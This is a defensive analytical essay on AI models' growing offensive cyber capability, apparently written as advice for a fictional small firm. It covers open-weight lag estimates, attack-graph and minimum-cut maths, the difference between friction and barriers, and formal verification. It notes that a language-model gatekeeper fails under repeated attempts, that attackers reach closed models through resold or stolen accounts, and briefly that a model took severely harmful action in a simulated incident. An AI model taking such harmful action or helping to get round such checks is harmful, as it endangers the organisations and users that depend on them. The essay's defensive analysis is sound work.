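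AISI's headline estimate of the open-weight lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate uses the best open-weight model for each kind of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, but attackers can download whichever model is best. AISI puts less weight on the cyber range results because it has few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

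The lag also depends on the skill. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation in which the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released about two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the same developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the range in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's average lies between those of Opus 4.6 (16 steps), released five months earlier, and Mythos Preview (22 steps), announced three months earlier,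 which suggests a lag of three to five months on this range.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Anthropic's model dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so attackers could download a comparable model about five months after Anthropic's.

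The claim that the models perform "comparably" rests on few runs. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed one new range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither got into Zero Energy, so that range doesn't show which is better. Overall, the results are consistent with either model being better. They do show that a freely downloadable model can complete ranges on which one of the best closed models of June succeeded only occasionally. Each success cost about $42.

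### Forecasting the next open-weight models

The NCSC published its own forecast in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency assumed a lag of four to six months and concluded that abilities like those of the models that solved Zero Energy will probably reach open-weight models during 2027. The agency also thinks any organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

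OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If AISI's range of four to seven months holds, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

This estimate assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the latest jump in capability. In July, AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether these developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro now appears to have repeated it, which makes the estimate more credible but does not guarantee that open-weight developers can repeat the latest jump.

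Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, may help explain why open-weight models follow closed ones so closely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model. If the accusation is right, each closed model helps to produce its open successor, and the lag may stay short however fast the frontier moves. But closed developers could then lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking the copying.

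A shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open-weight models are getting closer in ability. Suppose that the length of task the best models can handle doubles every D months, and that open-weight models trail by L months. The best closed models can then handle tasks that are longer by this factor:

Ability gap = 2^(L/D)

With AISI's November 2025 doubling time of eight months, a lag of six to ten months puts open-weight models behind the frontier by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. With its February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. Both ranges are rough because the lags and doubling times come from different sets of tests. They suggest that open-weight models trail by fewer months than before but have not clearly gained in relative ability, because the frontier is advancing faster.

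Pellworth has little reason to care about relative ability, however. Its network stays much the same from month to month, so the important date is when a cheap model can first get through it unsupervised. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW makes a similar point in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026). He thinks the weaker models matter more because they are "crossing a certain threshold" at which they become worth using than because they are catching up.

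### Closed models reach attackers too

Attackers can still get access to closed models during the lag. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed and criminal groups that seek anonymous, high-volume access to commercial models through pooled, resold and disposable accounts. The NCSC has found attackers buying access from illegal resellers, and Amazon has found others using stolen keys. Safeguards make misuse of these models rarer and harder but do not end it.

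Attackers with this access are hard to count because they obtain it to go unnoticed. Perhaps few of them can use the strongest models, which developers watch most closely. But an attacker with such an account can use the current frontier model without waiting for an open-weight equivalent.

### Hacking skill grows with programming skill

A developer with no interest in hacking may still make its models better at it, because programming and hacking both require a model to understand what code does and to keep trying until something works. For example, in May Google found a zero-day exploit, apparently developed with AI, that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the programmer had written an exception that contradicted the rule the program was supposed to enforce. Ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling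 of data, so they tend to miss such errors. A model can find them by working out what the programmer intended, which it also has to do when it reviews or repairs code.

Models have improved at security tasks and long software tasks over roughly the same period. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models went from apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025, while their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. General-purpose models have continued to improve at hacking since then. Johnson reports that in XBOW's tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed only 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without seeing a program's source code than an earlier version did with it.

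Two skills can rise together without one causing the other, and developers also deliberately train models for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for example, introduces a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short security tasks but nearly seven on a long operation, which suggests that the skills can also improve at different rates. AISI cannot tell whether models stall on its ranges because they lack hacking skill or because they cannot sustain a long plan.

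Hacking ability is probably in part a by-product of programming ability, though nobody has measured how large a part. Even a partial link means that when companies compete to sell better programming assistants, some of that competition benefits attackers, whether or not anyone trains a model to hack.

### More capability from the same model

A defender who watches only for new models will miss gains from a better harness, like the one in Booz Allen's tests, or from a larger computing budget. Attackers are already improving their harnesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group with suspected links to China give an agent a lasting memory of what it had learned about its target, a Japanese technology company or an East Asian security platform. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases.

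Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities. Working separately, the agents found 21 and used 6.5 million tokens. When they coordinated and shared information, they found 266 but used 27 million tokens. If the separate agents had kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate with the larger budget, they would have found about 87, so coordination seems to have roughly tripled the number found per token.

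Johnson doubts that many organisations could afford this kind of research, but the cost of the tokens is not obviously prohibitive. At the rate for AISI's runs with Claude Opus, 27 million tokens would cost about $23, although stronger models cost more and the two kinds of work may be priced differently. A better objection is that coordination does not always help. When Anthropic had agents build a video game together, the earlier models coordinated badly, and the later ones did better mostly by working apart. An intrusion in which each step depends on the last may also be harder to divide than a search through 15 separate projects.

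Cheap models make a large token budget easier to afford. An attempt at one of AISI's ranges with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' list prices and ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so an attacker's costs might differ.

At those prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the cost of one run with Opus. If a cheap model completed an operation in 1% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, 71 attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. A test of ten attempts would probably miss this, since a model with a 1% success rate fails all ten about 90% of the time. Ten failed attempts at a range are therefore weak evidence that an attacker could not use a cheap model to complete it.

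Ziegler says such repetition would not have worked six months earlier, because an open-weight model given a long and complex task "would just get lost". He says cheaper models can now sometimes overtake frontier models if given more time. Real attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons as each other, so 71 of them would probably add less than calculated.

### The model inside a product

Pellworth has more influence over its own agents, but its suppliers can still change what those agents can do. When a company rents a closed model, or buys software built on one, the model runs on someone else's computers, so the supplier can replace it without touching anything at the company. AISI lists one advantage of open-weight models as the provider's inability to change or withdraw them once they are in use.

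OpenAI's recent releases show how large a change could be. If the supplier of Pellworth's procurement agent had always used OpenAI's latest model, the agent would have moved from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6.2 Astra in November and gained much of the underlying ability that separated the two on Zero Energy. It would have safeguards that the tested models lacked, but the same permissions as before, which Pellworth would have to reconsider.

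A buyer can resist such changes. Some suppliers let customers stay on a chosen version of a model, which engineers call pinning. Pellworth could ask for this in its contracts, along with notice before any replacement. Pinning a closed model works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version running. Pellworth could keep the same version of an open-weight model indefinitely, though it would need the skill to run it safely or a host it trusts.

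Pinning a model version also has a drawback, because an older model is not always safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful action much less often than Mythos 5. A company that had pinned Mythos 5 would have held its agent's capability constant but kept the worse behaviour. Pinning also does nothing to limit agents run by anyone else.

### What developers and governments can change

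Developers and governments have choices that Pellworth lacks, including releasing a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explores options between fully open and fully closed models, including tiered release, in which the developer sets the degree of access according to the model's risks. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows why even a short interval between making a model available and releasing its weights can be useful. The model became available on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings on 23 July. A government with the necessary powers could use such an interval to demand changes before the weights are released, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

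Vetted access is meant to give defenders the strongest models first. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to approved security teams through its Daybreak programme. It says it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, and that it detects misuse and blocks high-risk activity. A company of eighty people may never join such a programme, but it could still benefit if the maker of its web shop's software uses the model to find and fix flaws. The company would then have to install the fixes quickly, because systems like exploit_agent build exploits from them.

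This head start may help defenders less than it appears to. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Without vetted access, though, attackers and defenders would get each new model on the same day, which would be worse for defenders.

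Account bans may also stall an operation while the attacker finds another account. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google disables accounts that it links to attackers and uses what it learns to improve its models' safeguards. But a ban has no effect on someone running an open-weight model on their own machines.

Governments can narrow access further by law. In June, the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Martin also reports that Anthropic decided in December to block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. A supplier can withdraw a use from every customer at once, which no defender could do alone.

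The export order controlled only one company's model, and about five months later anyone could download a Chinese model that performed similarly on AISI's ranges. Those months helped only organisations that used them to strengthen their systems. A longer delay would probably require agreement among the countries where developers publish capable open-weight models, or some way to stop developers from copying closed ones.

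### A given for one organisation

The argument for taking capability as given is that Pellworth cannot stop a developer from publishing a model, close a reseller or limit an attacker's budget. Developers and governments can do some of these things, and their decisions affect how many attackers have a strong model and how soon. The argument does not imply that they should stop trying, or that every attacker already has the best model.

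A delay is much more useful to a government than to someone designing a single network. Suppose Pellworth builds a network to last three years. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold over those three years. An extra delay of six months would reduce the growth available to ordinary attackers to about 80-fold. If doubling took eight months instead, the figures would be about 23-fold and 13-fold. These extrapolations are too long to rely on, but at either rate the delay could give thousands of organisations time to fix their systems, while Pellworth would still need a network that can withstand agents far more capable than those it faces today.

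## Controls that still work against a more capable attacker

Pellworth cannot test its network against future agents, but it can check whether each control would still hold against an attacker that never tired, tried every route and knew every published flaw. Attackers' agents came close to this in 2026, when they catalogued a directory of 110,000 entries and turned new security fixes into exploits unattended. Controls that pass this check should lose little effectiveness when the next model comes out, while those that fail rely on attacker limitations that Pellworth cannot control.

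### Friction and barriers

Friction protects a system by making an attack take more time, skill, patience or money. A barrier removes the route or the authority an attacker needs, so extra effort alone does not get through. If Pellworth moves the login page of its supplier portal to an unadvertised address, it adds friction, because an agent that keeps looking will find the page. Shutting the portal down is a barrier, because it leaves no login page to find.

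In the chain formula, friction lowers the probability p that an attacker completes a step, but p rises back towards 1 as the attacker's ability or budget grows. A working barrier keeps p at zero however much the attacker spends, so the attacker needs another route or a flaw in the barrier.

Some controls that look like barriers only add friction, because they usually work but sometimes fail. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a language model that decides which requests to allow. Even if it correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one request through in 100 tries, and a 99% chance in 500. An ordinary program that enforces a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating the request gains nothing.

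In principle, encryption only slows an attacker down, since anyone can guess a key, but a long enough key makes it a barrier in practice unless someone finds a shortcut. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each added bit doubles the work, so eight more bits would offset a 200-fold increase in the attacker's computing power. Mythos Preview found several shortcuts in the most widely used encryption libraries, but in its April 2026 account of the model's abilities, Anthropic attributes them all to mistakes in the programs and not to the underlying mathematics.

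### Principles from 1975

The distinction dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers, including least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule allows it, so a forgotten rule locks out an employee instead of possibly letting in an intruder. Complete mediation checks every access to every object. None of these principles depends on how hard the attacker tries, so they tend to produce barriers.

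Saltzer and Schroeder treated "work factor" separately, as an idea from physical security that fits computers imperfectly. It compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need 26 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses per second would need less than half a second.

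They also saw that the idea fits computers badly, because systematic guessing cannot defeat many computer protections. The attacker instead has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. This is still true, but AI models have made the search much shorter.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its April account. It warned that defences which make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" may become considerably weaker, because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, but it expected hard barriers to remain important. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises similar guidance on companies' own agents by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three colleagues. They say the most important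 control is a rule that refuses every use of a tool unless a policy allows it. Help Net Security concludes that the rest of the framework "buys time", while this rule still works when the model misbehaves.

### Ten controls

The table sorts ten common controls by what their strength depends on.

| Control | What its strength depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Login page at an unadvertised address | The attacker not finding it | Friction |
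| Password that a person made up | How many guesses the attacker can make | Friction |
| Blocklist of known malicious programs | The attacker reusing old tools | Friction |
| Written instructions to a company's own agent | The model following them every time | Friction |
| Human approval of risky actions | The reviewer's attention | Barrier if requests are rare, friction if frequent |
| Randomised memory layout | A secret that another flaw may reveal | In between |
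| Security update | The fix being complete | Barrier against that flaw only |
| Sandbox around a program | The sandbox having no usable flaw | Barrier |
| Rule that refuses anything not on a list | A short list, and no way around the check | Barrier |
| Removal of an unneeded service | Nobody switching it back on | Barrier |

Human approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that people who get too many requests approve them without reading them. Pellworth's finance manager may closely examine one unusual payment a week, but an agent that sends her 200 requests a day will eventually get a bad one approved.

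Memory randomisation is harder to classify as a control that still works. Operating systems load their core, the kernel, at an unpredictable position in memory, so that an attacker who can change the memory does not know which location to change. Anthropic lists this among the hard barriers, but it also describes nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine where it already had an ordinary account. In one of them, it used a flaw to get around the randomisation. Randomisation therefore forces an attacker to find two flaws where one would have been enough. That was a strong protection when flaws were scarce and few people could combine them, but it is weaker against a model that finds many flaws.

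### An attack graph for Pellworth

Where a control is placed matters more than whether it is a barrier. An attack graph maps an intrusion as a set of points and links, where each point is a position an intruder can hold, such as control of the web server, and each link is a step from one position to the next.

Suppose an agent on the internet is trying to take control of Pellworth's directory and has two routes, each with three steps. On the first, it exploits the unfixed flaw in the web shop, uses the contractor's password to get into the staff laptops, and takes over the administrator's open session on the directory. On the second, it steals the sales clerk's password, uses a flaw on her laptop to get wider rights on all the staff laptops, and takes over the same session.

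If the routes had nothing in common and the agent crossed each link with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of reaching the directory would be:

Chance of loss = 1 − (1 − p³)²

Suppose an attacker has two separate routes to a target, each with three links, and crosses each link independently with probability p. The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 5% when p is 0.3 and about 93% when p is 0.9. Tripling p makes each route 27 times as likely to succeed.

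Pellworth's routes do have something in common, because both end with the administrator's session. The agent has to cross that link whichever way it came, so the formula becomes:

Chance of loss = p × (1 − (1 − p²)²)

| Pellworth's network | Agent crosses each link 30% of the time | Agent crosses each link 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two entirely separate routes | 5.3% | 92.7% |
| Two routes that share the last link | 5.2% | 86.8% |
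| Web shop fixed, leaving one route | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Shared last link removed | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the web shop roughly halves the risk from the weaker agent but barely reduces the risk from the stronger one, which takes the other route. Making every link harder to cross helps more, but the gain doesn't last. If Pellworth made each link hard enough that the strong agent crossed it only 60% of the time, the chance of loss would fall from 87% to 35%. A better model that crossed each link 90% of the time would undo the whole improvement. Removing the shared link protects the directory against both agents. For example, the administrator could manage the directory only from a separate machine that the laptops can't reach.

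### Minimum cuts

A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from the attacker to the target, and the minimum cut is the smallest such set. At Pellworth, the minimum cut is a single link. If the two routes were separate, it would be two links, one from each route.

According to a standard theorem of graph theory, the number of links in the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that have no link in common. So if a tester finds two routes to the directory with no link in common, Pellworth knows that removing a single link won't protect it. Software can find minimum cuts quickly even in very large graphs, and can weight each link by the expense and disruption of removing it.

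Estimates of the work needed to close each link should account for whether the link will reopen. Suppose fixing the web shop takes one day, protecting the clerk's login takes two, and setting up a separate administration machine takes ten. Closing both entrances then takes the least work, at three days. But the web shop's link reopens whenever someone publishes a new flaw in its software. If that happens four times a year and Pellworth takes three weeks to install each fix, the link is open for 12 weeks a year. The separate machine is the better choice, provided that the administrator uses only that machine for administrative work.

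The zero in the table applies only to the graph as drawn. In the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models found routes that specialists had not intended. If there is a 20% chance that Pellworth's graph omits a route around the cut, and a strong agent completes that route 73% of the time, the chance of loss is about 15%. This is a reason to cut close to the target. Pellworth probably has entrances it doesn't know about, and a cut next to the directory also stops intruders who use them.

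Each target also needs its own graph. The web shop has to read the customer database to process orders, so an intruder who controls the web server may be able to read the database without accessing the directory.

### Barriers contain flaws

A barrier in a computer network is usually a program or a setting, and programs contain mistakes. Suppose a barrier has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would open it. If human attackers would find and use such a flaw one time in twenty, they get through 0.5% of the time. If agents would find and use it nine times in ten, they get through 9% of the time. The same barrier stops fewer agents because part of its apparent strength was friction, the difficulty of finding the flaw.

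If there is a 10% chance that a barrier has a flaw, an agent's chance of exploiting that flaw cannot exceed 10%, however capable the agent becomes. Defenders who assume a capable attacker should therefore focus on whether the flaw exists and give little weight to how well it is hidden. Engineers use the word "assurance" for evidence that a protection does what its owner believes it does.

Anthropic's April account gives examples of how hidden flaws become usable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that people had overlooked for 17 years and that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. The protections that would normally hinder an attacker happened not to apply to that part of the program. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart. Its programmers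 used a language that prevents most memory errors, but low-level code has to bypass those protections in places, and the flaw was in one of those places.

Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw in the virtual machine monitor into a working exploit. It also scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them. This was good evidence for those layers in April, but it is weaker now because OpenAI's later models solved, in about a day, a cyber range that their predecessors had failed to solve.

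Two barriers in a row are much stronger than one if they fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of having a flaw, the chance that both do is only 1%. If Pellworth buys both from the same company, they may share code, and a single flaw could open both.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification provides the strongest assurance. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A small checking program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Software testers more often use fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of generated inputs and detects crashes. Fuzzing finds many flaws but covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

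Proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as about 8,700 lines of code with a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

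Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The researchers took existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries and restated what each test looks for as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

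The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's proofs look slightly stronger than they are. They mostly establish that programs don't break, while seL4's proof establishes that the kernel does its job. Ruling out memory errors still removes a serious danger, because Mythos Preview exploited that kind of flaw in FreeBSD.

Writing the proofs also exposed errors that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines and says Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors along the way. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured documents. The errors averaged more than one per library across 123 libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project had already tested. Not all of them would help an attacker, but their number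 suggests that a barrier built from such libraries is more likely to contain a flaw than its owner assumes.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it keeps the wrong people out. A login page that accepts any password would pass, for example. Errors like this are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to find them worked best, which also helps attackers. Mythos Preview had already found several web applications that let a stranger make himself an administrator. To prove that a program has no such flaw, someone must first write down the rule that the flaw would break.

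The proofs also assume a simplified computer, with a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different system library. A basic routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in one for the x86 processors found in most office computers. Leip's team has produced what it believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of an ordinary x86 program, though that proof assumes one particular processor and no outside interference.

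Attackers can also attack the software around the proved code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. He found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus worry more about proofs of the wrong statement. In their example, a tool had to express in formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool's version required x to be a whole number, which the original claim did not. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote specifications of real systems that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46% of the time.

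Anthropic's proofs are less exposed to this problem than most. The fuzz tests existed beforehand, so Claude did not choose what to prove. The proofs also concern the compiled program, not a model's description of it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says that hearing a system is formally verified does not fill him with confidence in it. A buyer should ask what property the supplier proved and for which version of the program.

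Such a proof would not have stopped the attacks that succeeded through default passwords. Pellworth will benefit mainly through its suppliers, if they adopt the verified versions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names adoption, missing tools and cost as obstacles, and lists browsers and operating systems among the software most worth verifying. Judging by the attack graph, a small program that every route passes through should also be verified before a large one that an attacker can go around. Saltzer and Schroeder called for simple designs partly because people can inspect them thoroughly, and simple designs are also easier to prove correct.

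### What friction is still good for

Friction remains useful against attackers who look for cheap and easy targets, as most of those running ARTEX did in 2026.

But friction loses value as attacks get cheaper. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to its successor, so a measure that doubled the attacker's cost would not have offset the drop. Pellworth should reassess its friction measures whenever a much more capable or cheaper model appears, and drop those that demand more effort from its staff than from an agent.

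Friction also gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it. A six-hour delay protects Pellworth if someone investigates alerts within an hour, but not if it starts on a Friday night and nobody looks until Monday.

### When a barrier is worth its cost

Barriers get in the way of legitimate work. McKerchar reports that companies' trials of AI agents have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful. He finds that a strict list of permitted internet addresses prevents an agent from doing open-ended research, and that someone has to update the list for every new service.

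People also bypass barriers that annoy them. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If Pellworth's administrator finds the separate machine slow, he will make an exception and log in to the directory from his laptop, which restores the shared link.

A rough calculation helps Pellworth decide where the inconvenience is justified. Suppose losing the directory would cost $400,000 and one capable attacker tries each year. With the two routes that share a link, the expected annual loss is about $21,000 if the agent crosses each link 30% of the time and about $347,000 at 90%. A separate administration machine that costs $30,000 a year in equipment and lost time would cost more than the expected loss from the weaker agent. It pays for itself once agents cross each link more than about 34% of the time.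 Pellworth should make this comparison for the agents it expects to meet over the machine's lifetime, because if it considers only last year's agents, it could reject a barrier it will soon need.

The directory is a good place for a barrier because the possible loss is large and only one person has to change his habits. Blocking the link between the web shop and the customer database would be impractical because every order depends on it, but Pellworth can still restrict what passes through it. The database could refuse any request for more than one customer's record and release at most 60 records an hour, if the shop never needs more. The database has to enforce both limits itself because the intruder may control the shop. An agent would then need about two weeks to copy the records of 20,000 customers, which gives Pellworth a reasonable chance of noticing before it finishes.

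## Removing routes, credentials and known flaws

Most links in Pellworth's attack graph depend on a service exposed to the internet, a credential left where an intruder could find it, or a fix that nobody installed. Pellworth can remove many of these links without knowing which model an attacker will use. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) supports starting with them. By November the agency, which defends American government networks, had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks. Like the NCSC, it found that attackers use them to exploit familiar weaknesses, but in more organisations and through more paths into each.

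### Finding and closing routes

A company cannot close a route it has forgotten, so it needs an inventory first. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to list their systems and work out which ones are exposed to the internet, especially administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment. KBY Technologies suggests also naming an owner for each service and marking any that nobody could patch within a day.

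Suppose that in any given month, each internet-facing service has a 5% chance of containing a flaw an agent could use. If the flaws are independent, a company with 12 such services has a 46% chance of having at least one flaw. Cutting the number of services to three lowers the chance to 14%, but if the company has forgotten two others, the chance is really 23%. Pellworth should therefore check its records and also scan its own addresses from outside, repeating the scan regularly because staff and suppliers keep adding services.

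Agents can also learn a lot from what an organization publishes deliberately. In the July attack on Taiwan's government, agents mapped the connected systems from a single portal, largely by reading the login settings that such sites make public. Tenable recommends removing whatever outsiders don't need. That is worth doing, but it only makes an attack harder, because shared logins need some of this information to work and the agents got in through weak passwords and flaws on the servers.

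Services that only staff use can go behind a gateway that checks identity. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC wants many internet systems moved behind identity management or a corporate VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's network. The gateway blocks strangers' requests before they reach the program behind it, so outsiders can't use them to exploit a flaw in that program. Pellworth has to keep its web shop public, but it can put the page where staff change prices behind a gateway.

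The gateway itself has to face the internet, and attackers target devices like it. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that 14% of the flaws attackers exploited between January and August were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. According to SecurityWeek, attackers also used many of the previous year's zero-days against such appliances to get their first foothold. Still, a gateway exposes one possibly flawed program instead of many, which is worthwhile if Pellworth keeps the gateway up to date and the programs behind it still require their own login.

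In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC says "We all have systems we can't patch" and expects network design to matter more as a result. If such a system can be reached from the internet, its owner should replace it or take it offline. If the business depends on it, as a factory may depend on a 15-year-old controller, the owner can at least limit connections to one well-protected machine.

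### Separating networks

Segmentation removes routes inside the network. Pellworth's 80 laptops form 3,160 pairs, and on an undivided network an intruder on one laptop can try to connect to any of the other 79. Staff almost never need to connect one laptop directly to another, so a single firewall rule blocking such connections would remove all 3,160 routes with little disruption to anyone's work.

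But a rule works only if the equipment enforces it. The mistake in Zero Energy's router settings undid a careful division of the network because, according to Zorz, the router accepted connections from outside as though they came from inside. Pellworth can guard against such mistakes by trying to connect from the side that should be blocked after every change, and by making internal services check who is making each request, wherever it seems to come from.

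Segmentation also fails if one account or management tool works on both sides of the division. If the contractor's password works on both the web server and the laptops, an intruder who has it needs only one permitted connection between them.

Outgoing connections need limits too. Pellworth's web server may only need to contact a card processor and the source of its software updates. If the firewall blocks every other destination, an agent running on that server can't download tools, call the model that directs it, or send the customer database directly to the attacker. However, an attacker can still run the agent elsewhere and control the server through the same kind of connection that customers use, and data can leave through a permitted destination. The restriction works best on servers, which have few legitimate destinations, and is hard to maintain on laptops, whose users visit hundreds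 of sites.

### Passkeys

Closing routes does little against an intruder who can log in. In the Taiwan attack, agents took over accounts partly by generating likely passwords from employees' identifiers, and they also solved image CAPTCHAs. Tenable found no single catalogued flaw behind the campaign, so patching alone would not have stopped it.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. When Pellworth's sales clerk sets one up, her device creates a new pair for that site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends her device a random number. The device checks her fingerprint or PIN, then signs the number with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public key.

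The browser offers a passkey only to the site the device created it for, so the clerk has nothing to type or hand over on a fake login page, however convincing it looks. The signature also covers the site's address and that one random number, so an attacker who intercepts the signature cannot use it on another site or for a later login. The private key is far too long to guess, and a thief who copies the site's database gets only public keys. A six-digit code from a phone gives much less protection, because the clerk can type it into the fake page and the attacker can use it on the real one before it expires.

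Moving only some employees to passkeys helps less than a company might expect. Suppose a well-written message has a 3% chance of getting any one employee to enter a password on a fake page. If an agent sends it to all 80 people at Pellworth, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of them will. Moving 70 of them to passkeys still leaves a 26% chance among the other ten. Those ten should be the people whose accounts would let an attacker do the least damage.

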